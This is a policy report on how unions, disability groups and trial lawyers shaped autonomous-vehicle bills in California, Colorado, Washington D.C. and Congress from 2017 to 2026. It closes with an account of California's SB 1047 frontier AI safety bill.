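Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. AB 316 had passed with 69 votes in the Assembly and 36 in the Senate. Legislators had until March 3, 2024, to override the veto, according to Plural Policy, but they did not. The original votes probably overstated support for the bill. A Democrat could please the unions by voting yes and let the governor take the blame for stopping it. Voting to override would have meant a public fight with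 the governor, who could veto their other bills.

Timing also helped Polis in Colorado. The House Appropriations Committee held HB26-1286 for seven weeks, and the Senate didn't pass it until May 12, at the end of a session limited to 120 days. The legislature had adjourned by the time Polis vetoed the bill.

Both governors also faced an industry that could leave their states. Truck developers can test in Texas, and several already do. A warehouse that serves Los Angeles has to be near Los Angeles, so Amazon could not credibly threaten to leave over the quota laws. Newsom's office and his second veto message both emphasized competition with other states.

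Newsom could leave the question to the DMV instead of signing the bill. His 2023 veto had no immediate effect on the unions, because the department still excluded heavy autonomous trucks. But it left the decision with an agency under the governor's control, which reversed the policy two and a half years later. There was also no easy compromise like the one that saved the "No Robo Bosses" bill, because a truck either has a driver or it doesn't. Colorado's expiry date gave opponents little reason to drop their opposition, because a five-year requirement would still keep developers from selling driverless trucking during that time.

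The Teamsters have since turned to the next governor. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks*, described driverless trucks as a litmus test for Democrats seeking labor's support in the June primary. Xavier Becerra, who went on to face Republican Steve Hilton in November, committed to reversing the DMV's truck rules if elected (Teamsters (2026)). Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Repealing the rules would normally require public rulemaking, which took the DMV twenty months from first draft to adoption. Truck provisions pending in Congress could also override the state's decision.

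## Robotaxis in Washington, D.C.: unions, disability groups and a failed bill

In California and Colorado, unions persuaded the legislators but not the governors. In Washington, D.C., they instead opposed a bill to allow driverless taxis, and the bill died in a council committee. The District lets companies test self-driving cars only with a person aboard. The District Department of Transportation (DDOT) has been responsible for years for creating a permit for driverless testing, but has not finished it. A D.C. bill needs two council votes and the mayor's approval, after which Congress has 30 days to review it.

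Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transportation committee, introduced the bill with two colleagues on May 1, 2026. Allen had studied the issue with trial lawyers, traffic safety experts and labor advocates, according to Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026). As introduced, the Council of the District of Columbia's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) included the trial lawyers' two main demands. It treated the company holding the permit as the car's licensed driver and barred the company from making customers agree to arbitration.

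More than 80 people and organizations testified at a July 13 hearing that lasted about ten hours. Industry and business groups mostly supported the bill but disliked its fees and limits, while unions and rideshare drivers opposed it (Fischer and Reinstein, *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*, 2026). The Coalition for Smarter Growth backed the bill on behalf of people who want walkable neighborhoods and good transit (*Support for the B26-0684*, 2026). The area's cyclists' association praised the bill's caution (WABA, 2026).

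### What changed between May and November

Allen spent the summer negotiating and published a new version, dated November 9, on November 10. Rogers (2026) compared the two texts in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, written for the Innovation Majority Institute, which favors self-driving cars.

| Subject | May 1 | November 9 | Who wanted the November terms |
|---|---|---|---|
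| Right to organize | None | Rideshare drivers, and contractors who maintain the vehicles or chargers, could bargain collectively | Probably the service employees' and machinists' unions, which had won similar rights elsewhere |
| Fleet size | 200 per operator until DDOT approved an expansion plan | 200 per operator and 800 citywide; any more would need a new law | Not the industry, which wanted no cap |
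| Entry fees | $1 million to apply and $5 million for the permit | $15,000 to apply and $750 per vehicle | Industry |
| Charge per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents | Industry |
| Missed DDOT deadline | DDOT explains the delay in writing | The application counts as approved | Whoever proposed it, applicants gain |
| Wheelchair access | Only an app that disabled people could use | First accessible vehicles by 2032, 20 percent of each fleet by 2034 | Wheelchair users, a national blind group and the city's for-hire agency |
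| Forced arbitration | Banned | Banned | Trial lawyers |

The industry won cuts to the per-mile charge, which seemed to matter less to Waymo than the fleet cap. Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026) reports that Matt Walsh, the company's eastern policy chief, objected to the cap, but it describes Waymo as unconcerned about the charge. The Sierra Club had wanted regular reviews of the charge, with possible increases and higher rates for cars driving without passengers (James, 2026, *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections for Transit, Traffic Congestion*). The citywide cap addressed the concerns of environmentalists, unions and drivers, so no single group could claim it as its own.

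Automatic approval was the biggest change in the industry's favor. Allen had a reason for it, since DDOT had taken so long over driverless testing. But it would also have let an unsafe company get a permit because DDOT hadn't finished reviewing its application in time. The November text let DDOT immediately stop an operator that posed an imminent threat to the public, though this safeguard would work only once the cars were on the road.

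In the November text, Allen also replaced the rules for cars that people own with a study due by 2028. Under the May text, the manufacturer of the self-driving system would have been liable for crashes the system caused, without the victim having to prove a defect. Its insurance of at least $5 million would have paid before the owner's policy. This resembled Britain's rule, except that in Britain the motorist's insurer pays first.

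### The committee's vote

The committee killed the bill on November 12, two days after Allen published the new text (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). The main objection inside the council was about jobs. Janeese Lewis George, a councilmember and by then the presumptive next mayor, had written in October that the city faced "a jobs crisis" and should not rush the legislation that year (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). In February, Axios' *Waymo steps up lobbying after D.C. delays robotaxis* (2026) reported that she wanted a safety study first.

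Three unions testified together against the May bill: Teamsters Local 639, Service Employees International Union (SEIU) 32BJ and Amalgamated Transit Union (ATU) Local 689. Bill Davis, president of the Teamsters local, said its "so-called 'guardrails'" failed to protect workers (Teamsters (2026)). Davis told Velazquez (2026), a reporter for Prism, that self-driving vehicles could cut hours or eliminate jobs for a couple thousand workers, including the city's 1,500 UPS delivery drivers. The bill covered goods as well as passengers, so it did threaten UPS drivers, though not immediately. In a March statement for ATU Local 689, which represents bus and rail workers, Girardi (2026) opposed a similar Maryland bill, calling the technology dangerous and saying the state would repeat the mistakes it had made with rideshare companies.

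The evidence on drivers' earnings comes mostly from Gridwise, a company that collects data on gig work. Its figures show that Uber and Lyft trips in Los Angeles, where Waymo operates, fell by 9.7 percent from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with 2.6 percent nationally. Hourly pay also fell in Los Angeles, Austin and San Francisco. That fits the unions' argument, but the huge wildfires in early 2025 and other events may also have contributed to the declines in Los Angeles.

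The November cap would have limited job losses. If each of 800 robotaxis did the work of three full-time drivers, which is a guess, they would replace 2,400 drivers in a city with about 35,000 gig workers. That is a serious loss for those drivers, but much smaller than the one unions described at the hearing, when the bill still included a way to expand fleets further. A later council could, however, have raised the cap.

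### Why the concessions did not win over the unions

The Teamsters' spokesperson had already told Bloomberg Government in May that the union would try to block any bill that did not both require a human operator and let communities set their own rules. Allen's bill met the second condition because it was a local rule, but no bill to let taxis run without drivers can meet the first.

The right to organize would also have gone mostly to other people, since UPS drivers and transit workers already have unions. The obvious beneficiaries were rideshare drivers, whom federal law generally treats as independent contractors with no right to bargain collectively, and the unions that recruit them. One of those unions, the machinists' union, opposed the May bill only "as written", said it welcomed innovation that helps workers, and asked for stronger protections (IAM Union (2026)). SEIU 32BJ also had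 an interest because some of its members drive for Uber and Lyft to supplement their pay as guards or cleaners. Allen had the best chance of persuading these unions.

The offer had a weakness even for them, because a drivers' union can bargain with Uber over pay per trip but cannot make passengers choose a car with a driver. If the union wins higher pay and fares go up, robotaxis become cheaper by comparison. Collective bargaining would have helped most while there were few robotaxis.

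Allen also reduced the money for displaced drivers. The May version of the bill would have given half its revenue after running costs to training and job programs for them, while the November version would have given a quarter, for three years only. If a company ran 200 cars for three years and each covered 50,000 miles a year (an invented figure), it would pay $6 million in fees and $4.5 million in mileage charges under the May terms, and drivers' programs would get up to $5.25 million. Under the November terms it would pay about $2.4 million in all, and the drivers' share would be about $600,000. Waymo had said publicly in July that it supported the aim of paying for worker transition, so Allen may have given up this money for little in return.

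The unions could also expect a better deal by waiting. ATU Local 689 had endorsed Lewis George for mayor in December 2025, according to a City Journal opinion piece that attacked the alliance as self-serving. In July, Axios's reporter guessed that labor was holding out for the best deal it could get and would have more bargaining power with Lewis George in office. Automatic approval made the November bill worse from this point of view, because under the old rules a mayor who doubted the technology could let applications sit at DDOT, which is part of the mayor's administration.

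These explanations all rest on what the unions said about the May bill, because they had only two days to respond publicly to the new one. The operator demand is the best-supported explanation. It is also the hardest for a sponsor to address, whereas Allen could have restored the training money.

### New York and Boston

In February 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a plan to permit commercial robotaxi service before it reached a committee vote. New York City let Waymo's eight-vehicle pilot expire on March 31, and in late April Mayor Zohran Mamdani was showing no eagerness to revive it, according to the transport writer Zipper (2026) in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*. Bloomberg Government listed New York among the states where labor groups had blocked the industry that year. As in Washington, the unions were defending existing rules and did not need a bill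 of their own.

Unions in Boston went further and rallied for a Massachusetts bill, sponsored by Representative Steve Owens, that would require a human operator in any autonomous vehicle carrying passengers or goods (The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam*, 2025). The same week, unions campaigned against a second state bill that would have stopped cities from banning driverless cars (Worcester Business Journal's *Union pushes back against bill blocking municipalities from banning autonomous cars*). A Boston ordinance requiring human operators would depend on whether the second bill passed, because the state could override it.

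Massachusetts is also a rough test of Allen's main concession. Its voters gave rideshare drivers the right to unionize in November 2024, seven months before that rally, but this did not make the unions more willing to accept driverless cars. The head of Greater Boston's labor council still warned that the cars would displace 70,000 app-based drivers, the same number the machinists and SEIU had won the chance to represent.

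### What disabled riders asked for

The wheelchair deadlines in the November bill came out of a disagreement among disabled residents. Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind, who has never been able to drive, wants driverless cars in the city and described the "freedom" of riding in one. Some rideshare drivers refuse the trip when they see her guide dog, according to NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*. A driverless car removes that problem. Other national blind groups have sided with the industry on particular bills. The National Federation of the Blind and the Blinded Veterans Association joined Waymo in supporting a federal access bill (Rep. Stanton's office, 2024), and the federation's California affiliate opposed that state's delivery bill.

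The American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) was more conditional. In a study it cited, 74 percent of blind and low-vision people thought developing autonomous vehicles was important, compared with 41 percent of sighted people. But only 49 percent of the blind people who had used one found it fully accessible. Riders had trouble finding the car and knowing where it had let them out. One reported being dropped "nowhere near my actual destination" more times than they could count. The foundation wanted the council to encourage the service but require an accessible app, controls and emergency exits, and, eventually, driverless vehicles that take wheelchairs.

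Wheelchair users had more to lose from a quick approval. Kelly Mack, a wheelchair user, finds that most accessible Ubers and Lyfts cancel, and once had to arrive at the airport a day before an early flight because the city's paratransit service could not guarantee a vehicle. At the hearing, Mack asked the council to require access so that disabled people would not have to sue for it. Heidi Case, who also uses a wheelchair, told NOTUS that they supported other disabled people getting what they needed but wanted broader requirements.

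Waymo answered that it does not build vehicles and had found no electric model that was both wheelchair-accessible and suitable for its equipment. It could offer accessible cars with human drivers, as it does in some other cities. The director of D.C.'s Department of For-Hire Vehicles found this ironic, because the city requires taxi companies, which are small businesses that do not build cars either, to keep 20 percent of their fleets accessible. The comparison is a little unfair, since a taxi owner can buy an accessible van today and nobody sells a driverless one. The November text handled this difference fairly well. It would have required operators to start adding accessible driverless vehicles 18 months after the department certified that one was in commercial service elsewhere in the country, or by January 1, 2032, whichever came first.

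A four-year gap was still likely, because paid rides could hardly have started before 2028. If the city waits until every vehicle can take a wheelchair, blind riders go years without a service they could use now, and wheelchair users gain nothing in the meantime. Wheelchair users reply that companies have little reason to add access once their cars are running. The city's history supports them. The council approved Uber and Lyft over a decade ago without requiring accessible rides, and taxis still provide about 96 percent of the city's wheelchair-accessible trips, more than 166,000 of them in 2025. The foundation for the blind agreed and urged the council to set the rules before thousands of vehicles were on the road. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities has also asked Congress for access rules.

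### The taxi and rideshare bill

The access rules for robotaxis failed with Allen's bill, but the council has since advanced access rules for taxis and services such as Uber and Lyft. They are part of the For-Hire Passenger Service Reform Act (B26-0818), which the council approved in a first vote. Councilmember Brianne Nadeau introduced the bill, which would also make prices clearer and drivers' pay more predictable. It would not open the city to driverless cars.

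AAPD and the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund both welcomed the vote. According to AAPD (2026), companies would have to offer accessible rides in the same app everyone else uses. They could face fines for excessive delays and for each accessible trip a rider requested but did not get. A 25-cent surcharge on trips in vehicles that cannot take a wheelchair would go into a fund to buy and convert accessible ones, help drivers with costs and subsidize rides. Drivers could not refuse a wheelchair user or a service animal, charge extra for an accommodation, or insist that a disabled passenger bring an attendant. AAPD backs these penalties even though Uber is one of its supporters.

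These provisions address the cancellations Mack described more directly than Allen's bill did, and much sooner than 2032. They would probably help Stanley less. The law already forbids companies to discriminate against disabled riders, yet drivers still turn guide dogs away, so a new ban will matter only if the city enforces it. The bill also depends on people willing to drive accessible vehicles, and the city's taxi companies are short of drivers. The two measures could therefore help different riders, and passing this one would not settle whether robotaxis should come.

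The council has not enacted it. The two groups urged members to keep the access provisions in the final vote, which they expect on December 15. After that, the mayor would still have to approve it and Congress would have to review it.

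## Self-driving vehicle bills in the US Congress, 2017 to 2026

Congress has been trying since 2017 to pass a national law on self-driving vehicles, but it has yet to enact one. The first bills covered cars and left out heavy trucks, as the Teamsters wanted. By 2026, rules for trucks had become easier to advance. A House committee approved a bill that included rules for self-driving trucks with only two members opposed, while a bill on cars passed its subcommittee by one vote.

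### The 2017 bills

The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017 by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted. In October the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a companion bill, AV START, from the committee's Republican chairman, John Thune of South Dakota, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat.

Federal vehicle standards assume a human driver, with rules such as those on steering wheels and mirrors, and a manufacturer could get an exemption for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Section-by-Section Analysis*, AV START would have raised that limit to 50,000 in the first year, 75,000 in the second and up to 100,000 after that. In return, manufacturers would have sent the Department of Transportation (DOT) a safety report on nine subjects, including cybersecurity, data recording and how the vehicle behaves after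 a crash. DOT could have used the reports in enforcement but could not have kept a vehicle off the market because of a poor report. States would have kept control of licensing, insurance and traffic, but not of vehicle design, construction or performance. Disability groups could point to a clause, absent from the House bill, that barred states from discriminating against disabled people when licensing the use of driverless vehicles.

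AV START covered only vehicles of 10,000 pounds or less, which excluded most heavy trucks and buses. The Teamsters had lobbied for that limit, and the American Trucking Associations, the main trade group for trucking companies, had lobbied against it. The committee's analysis gives no reason for the limit, so the evidence for the union's influence is circumstantial. House sponsors had another reason to leave out trucks, because different House committees handle car design and trucking. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees both and could have included trucks, so the union's lobbying is the likelier explanation there.

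### How five senators held up AV START

AV START never reached the Senate floor. The Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018) explains how a few opponents could stop it. Confirming a single nominee could take thirty hours of debate, so the majority leader saved floor time for must-pass measures and called up other bills only if every senator agreed to a time limit beforehand. In a March 2018 letter, Democrats Dianne Feinstein, Kirsten Gillibrand, Ed Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Tom Udall objected to the bill because of concerns about safety, security and the preemption of state rules. Reason's *The Senate's Driverless Car Bill Is Broadly Deregulatory and Promisingly Bipartisan* judged that the bill would almost certainly have passed if it had come to a vote.

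The same month, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The crash made cautious senators more cautious, but opposition to the bill had begun earlier. Feinstein had said in December 2017 that she was "strongly opposed", and groups representing governors and cities thought the bill took too much power from them. Supporters tried unsuccessfully to attach AV START to a law renewing the Federal Aviation Administration. In July, more than 100 organizations, from General Motors to Mothers Against Drunk Driving, also failed to persuade Congress to make the bill a priority.

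### The arbitration text of December 2018

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, wanted the bill to ban forced arbitration in self-driving car companies' contracts with customers. *American Association for Justice Places Trial Lawyer Interests over Saving Lives*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, called this a consolation prize for a Supreme Court defeat that May over employment contracts, and at most tangential to the bill. The lawyers did have money at stake, but the issue also mattered to injured passengers, whom such clauses keep out of court.

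Committee staff released a new draft on December 3. It made arbitration agreements signed before a dispute unenforceable in claims over death, injury or damage from an automated vehicle. Vehicles that complied with federal safety standards were exempt from this rule, which, as the Eno Center for Transportation pointed out, gave manufacturers a reason to want standards for automated vehicles soon. The draft also removed wording that had protected injury claims only "subject to" part of the preemption clause. Trial lawyers had good reason to distrust such a phrase after the Supreme Court's airbag decision in *Geier*. Other changes responded to cyclists and pedestrians, who had wanted evidence that the cars could detect them, and explicitly limited many provisions to passenger vehicles.

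That Monday AAJ told lawmakers it could support the arbitration and preemption language. On Friday, after reading the rest of the draft, it opposed the bill, saying that several new sections would harm the rights of consumers, passengers and other road users. It offered to reconsider once there was another draft. Thune told Bloomberg Government that the lawyers' support was key to winning over most Democrats, whose votes the sponsors needed to attach the bill to a year-end spending package. The sponsors failed to attach it, and AV START died when that Congress ended.

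Opposition from the trial lawyers' association, AAJ, probably decided the matter for undecided Democrats, but the bill had other problems. Feinstein, Blumenthal and Markey had told reporters earlier that week that they still had concerns, so the arbitration concession had not won them over. Jan Schakowsky, the lead Democratic sponsor of the House bill, said the draft fell "woefully short" on safety, privacy and accountability, and opposed rushing it through on a spending bill. The sponsors had spent months negotiating the section AAJ cared about most, then lost its support over sections they had added for other reasons.

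### The 2026 bill on cars

Robert Latta, the Ohio Republican who introduced the 2017 bill, introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) on February 5, 2026. It would override state laws on self-driving vehicles and let manufacturers build cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). It would require more evidence of safety than the 2017 bills, since a company would have to prepare a safety case for an automated driving system before selling it.

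On February 10, 2026, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send H.R. 7390 to the full committee, according to The Trucker. The industry had pushed for the bill, and unions had opposed it. In 2017 the House had approved similar preemption language without objection. By June 2026 the full committee had approved a separate vehicle safety bill with no major provisions on automated driving, and the committee's leaders still hoped to include H.R. 7390 in the final highway package.

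### What the highway bill would require of trucks

That package was the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a five-year, $580 billion renewal of highway, transit and rail programs. Sam Graves, the Missouri Republican who chairs the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, and Rick Larsen of Washington, its senior Democrat, needed more than eighteen months to agree on it, according to Trucking Dive. They released it on May 17, 2026. Its rules on automated commercial vehicles start at 10,001 pounds, so they cover the trucks that AV START excluded, as well as large passenger vehicles and vehicles that carry hazardous materials. They don't cover most robotaxis.

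*The BUILD America 250 Act*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, describes the central requirement as a safety case, in which each manufacturer would have to show that its vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. DOT would write a performance standard within two years, and the manufacturer would certify this itself. American carmakers already certify their own vehicles, but under standards with specific tests that anyone can repeat, such as measuring whether a car stops within a maximum distance. A safety case is an argument, and Sidley notes that it is unclear how regulators would judge whether one is adequate.

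The bill would require a licensed human operator aboard trucks carrying placarded hazardous materials (loads dangerous enough to need warning signs) and vehicles that mainly carry children. A Level 3 truck, which can call on a human to take over, would need a driver in the driver's seat. Other Level 4 and 5 trucks could travel with no one aboard.

Anyone driving or assisting a truck remotely would need to be qualified to drive one, and time spent monitoring would count toward the legal limits on driving hours. Remote staff and dispatchers would have to be in the United States. DOT could not exempt automated trucks from inspections.

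The manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck would take on a driver's legal duties while the system is driving, but this would not affect existing injury claims under state law. For trucks, the provision meets the trial lawyers' demand for a specific entity responsible for safe driving.

The industry's clearest gain was a rule about warning lights. Federal regulations require a trucker who stops on a highway to put warning devices at three places on the road within ten minutes. A truck without a person aboard cannot do that, so Reason (2026) called the rule "a de facto ban" on driverless trucks. The bill would let any truck use flashing beacons on the cab instead, making permanent a temporary waiver that regulators granted in October 2025.

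Two provisions deal with the effect on workers. Within a year of enactment, DOT would start a grant program to train drivers, mechanics and others to operate and maintain automated trucks. It would also appoint an 18-member committee within 90 days to advise on the detailed rules, with seats for labor, industry, insurers, safety advocates, police and researchers. Among other questions, the committee would consider how many trucks each remote worker may oversee, which matters more for jobs than the licensing rule does. With a hypothetical limit of ten, the rule would keep one licensed worker for every ten trucks. The committee would recommend a limit, but DOT would make the decision.

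The bill offers disability groups a study of curbs, sidewalks and pick-up zones that could make automated taxis easier to use, particularly for wheelchair users, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS BUILD America 250 Section by Section*. Better curbs would not help people whose wheelchairs don't fit through the vehicle's door. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities had asked for binding access standards for the vehicles themselves.

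### Crash reports

Congress has not passed a law on self-driving vehicles, so the federal rule on reporting their crashes came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle design standards. Its 2021 standing general order, amended three times since, requires companies to report most crashes involving automated vehicles. An agency can issue such an order quickly, but it can also withdraw it without Congress's approval.

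H.R. 8870 would write most of the order's requirements into law for commercial vehicles, but robotaxi companies would still report only because NHTSA requires it. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, study what changes to NHTSA's crash data are needed for safe deployment, in consultation with police, manufacturers, safety advocates and unions.

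The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would instead create a national crash database, with a rule due by September 30, 2026, a date that has already passed. According to Congress.wiki's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, the bill would also override some state reporting rules, so a state that wanted its own crash records might have to rely on the federal ones. California's legislature sought such records when it passed a crash-reporting bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

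### The disagreement over state laws

The main groups describe the highway bill's preemption clause differently. *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (Office of Rep. Vince Fong, 2026) says it establishes a federal framework over state laws requiring human drivers. Fong, a California Republican, had introduced the truck provisions as a separate bill. *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes the same effect but condemns it. But Teamsters president Sean O'Brien praised the bill for "establishing an autonomous vehicle framework for state and local governments to build upon" (Teamsters, 2026).

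The text is closer to O'Brien's description. It extends the transportation secretary's existing power to override state truck-safety rules to cover automated trucks. To use that power, the secretary must find that a state rule goes further than a federal one, and that it either has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The state law stands until DOT makes that finding, which it has rarely done. In 2018 DOT overrode California's meal and rest break rules for truckers, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision because courts then deferred to an agency's reading of its own statute. The Supreme Court has since ended that deference, which should make the next override harder to defend.

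Fong's account fits his earlier bill, the AMERICA DRIVES Act, much better. That bill would have directly preempted state laws requiring a person in an automated truck, according to Safety+Health's *House bill aimed at creating a federal regulation for autonomous big rigs*. The committee's version dropped this provision, the industry's largest concession. But this does not permanently protect the states. A law requiring a person in the truck, like the bills that legislators in California and Colorado passed and their governors vetoed, would be an obvious first target for a transportation secretary who favored driverless trucks.

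### Changes in committee

The committee worked on the bill from 10 a.m. on May 21 until about 1 a.m. the next day, then approved it 62 to 2. The leaders of both parties had agreed to defend their deal, so most amendments that would have upset it failed. The results below come from the Association of Metropolitan Planning Organizations' amendment tracker (AMPO (2026)) and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250*.

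| Amendment | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Require a human operator on larger transit buses and motorcoaches for ten years | García (Democrat) | Failed on a voice vote |
| Have the rulemaking committee consider effects on jobs | Pou (Democrat) | Withdrawn |
| Raise minimum insurance for trucks from $750,000 to $5 million | García (Democrat) | Withdrawn |
| Let states opt in to interstate trucks of up to 91,000 pounds | Johnson (Republican) | Adopted 35–29 |
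| Limit network companies' liability for other people's negligence | Fong (Republican) | Adopted 35–31 |
| Protect car-sharing platforms and owners from similar liability | Nehls (Republican) | Adopted 36–28 |

The amendment by García (2026) shows what a union-friendly rule for buses might look like. It would have required an operator on board for ten years, and presidents could have extended that period one year at a time to a maximum of fifteen. After that, the requirement would have remained unless a federal testing center found that nobody needed to be aboard for nine tasks, such as operating wheelchair ramps, dealing with unruly passengers and making "ethical judgments", which would be hard for any testing center to assess. Still, the American Bus Association's *House Highway Bill Advances Out of Committee with Additional Motorcoach Improvements* (2026) shows that motorcoach companies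 shared the underlying concern, because their drivers handle evacuations, baggage and passengers who need help.

The close votes on liability show that the old dispute continued. Fong's amendment concerned "vicarious" liability, which makes one party pay for another's negligence. The term "network companies" usually means platforms such as Uber. The margin was four votes, while the same committee approved the whole bill by a margin of sixty.

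The 62–2 vote is weak evidence of agreement on automated trucks in particular, because members were voting on roads, bridges and transit for their districts. Nobody forced a recorded vote on the automated truck provisions. Better evidence is that only a few members tried to change those provisions, and that groups that usually fight over automated trucks wrote in support.

### What each group said

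The self-driving industry's association gave the bill "strong support" in a letter to Graves and Larsen, singling out the beacons and the national performance standard (AVIA (2026)). The American Trucking Associations praised the committee's vote. Truck inspectors and enforcement officials backed the bill through their association, the CVSA, which listed the automated truck framework among the bill's contents.

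Unions also welcomed the bill. The Transport Workers Union (TWU), which represents bus and rail workers, called it "a massive win for workers" in *Surface Transportation Reauthorization bill is a Massive Victory for Workers* and said it had helped draft the automated vehicle provisions (TWU (2026)). The union has an interest in claiming credit, but the school bus rule does protect jobs the union says it set out to protect. For city bus drivers, "massive" seems too strong. The bill lets DOT set extra requirements for transit vehicles but does not make it require an operator on board, which is why García offered the amendment.

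The critics were mostly smaller trucking businesses and safety campaigners. Collin Long of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their trucks, objected to letting manufacturers certify themselves. "We don't really trust the AV manufacturers," Long told Marquette (2026), in *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking*. Wilson (2026) reported in Streetsblog's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that road-safety groups wrote in June that the bill fell short on vehicle safety, and that other advocates said it would speed the spread of untested automated vehicles.

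### Why trucks became easier than cars

Leaving trucks out of a federal bill no longer protected drivers. In 2017 driverless freight was still experimental, so an exclusion did the industry little harm and gave the Teamsters time. By 2026, according to Fong's office, 35 states allowed some form of automated truck testing or deployment. The developer Aurora planned to have more than 200 self-driving trucks by the end of the year (Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*), and regulators had already waived the rule on warning devices. Without a federal law, those trucks would operate mostly under the rules of states such as Texas, so the unions now had a reason to want a federal minimum.

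Freight also avoids the arbitration dispute that helped defeat AV START, because a driver hit by a freight truck has not agreed to any terms of service. Making the manufacturer responsible as the driver gives the victim someone to sue, and the bill leaves state injury law in place.

Preemption was probably the most important difference between H.R. 7390 and the truck provisions. Both rely on safety cases, and Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, noted how much they have in common. Unions fought H.R. 7390, which would override state laws outright, but praised the truck provisions, which leave state laws in place until DOT acts. The bills also went to different committees, so the comparison is not clean. The Energy and Commerce Committee handles vehicle design, whereas the Transportation Committee handles trucking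 operations and could put the truck rules in a must-pass bill with many other provisions its members wanted.

### What labor gained and gave up

Unions won a requirement for a person aboard vehicles used for school transport and hazardous cargo, domestic jobs for licensed remote staff, money for training, a seat on the rulemaking committee and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. In a statement issued before the congressional committee met, O'Brien also thanked it for protective barriers around transit bus drivers and a provision against Chinese-owned bus manufacturers. He asked it to add the Railway Safety Act and not to increase truck weights. The unions won the first but not the second, because the committee adopted the pilot program for 91,000-pound trucks.

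In return, the Teamsters accepted a federal bill without their central demand, a general operator requirement. H.R. 8870 would also fund training but not replace lost wages, and its advisory committee would not be assigned to examine job losses, a task Pou's amendment would have added. The bill would permanently end a warning-device rule that, whatever its purpose, had required a person on every truck. The union may have thought it was giving up little, since the waiver had already suspended that rule and it could still ask state legislatures to require drivers. But the states have not done so yet, and a federal standard would give the next governor who vetoes a driver bill another reason to call it unnecessary.

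### Where the bill stood after the election

The full House has not voted on H.R. 8870. Peters and colleagues wrote in the headline of their law firm alert that the House had passed it, but correctly wrote in the first paragraph that the committee had. The highway law it was meant to replace was due to expire on September 30, and the House had not debated the bill when Democrats won the chamber in November. On November 6, Davis thought a vote in the remaining weeks was unlikely. Without one, the bill will expire when this Congress ends in January, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

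Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee next year, said in November that he would not start from scratch because "we just don't have the time". That favors keeping the truck provisions roughly as they are. But as many as a third of the committee's seats may change hands, and the amendments on bus operators and job losses came from Democrats, who will then be in the majority. The industry has reason to prefer the May text to whatever that committee would write from scratch.

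## State laws on the most advanced AI models: California and New York

While Congress was working on self-driving trucks, California and New York wrote the first American safety laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Legislators in both states identified these models partly by the computing power used to train them, more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Both legislatures first passed bills that would have barred companies from releasing models that were too dangerous, but the laws the governors eventually signed mainly require companies to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

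### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of Wiener's next bill, SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it, be able to shut it down completely, and take reasonable measures to prevent "critical harm". That meant mass deaths, or at least $500 million in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable.

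Outside auditors would have checked each developer's compliance every year. A new state board would have written guidance and updated the definition of covered models. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. The bill did not give private parties a right to sue over violations.

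### The fight over SB 1047 and the veto

AI safety groups sponsored the bill. The unions SEIU and SAG-AFTRA (which represents actors) supported it, as did Elon Musk of xAI. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took a middle position. In the summer of 2024 it asked for amendments, including limits on the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. After Wiener accepted several, the company judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

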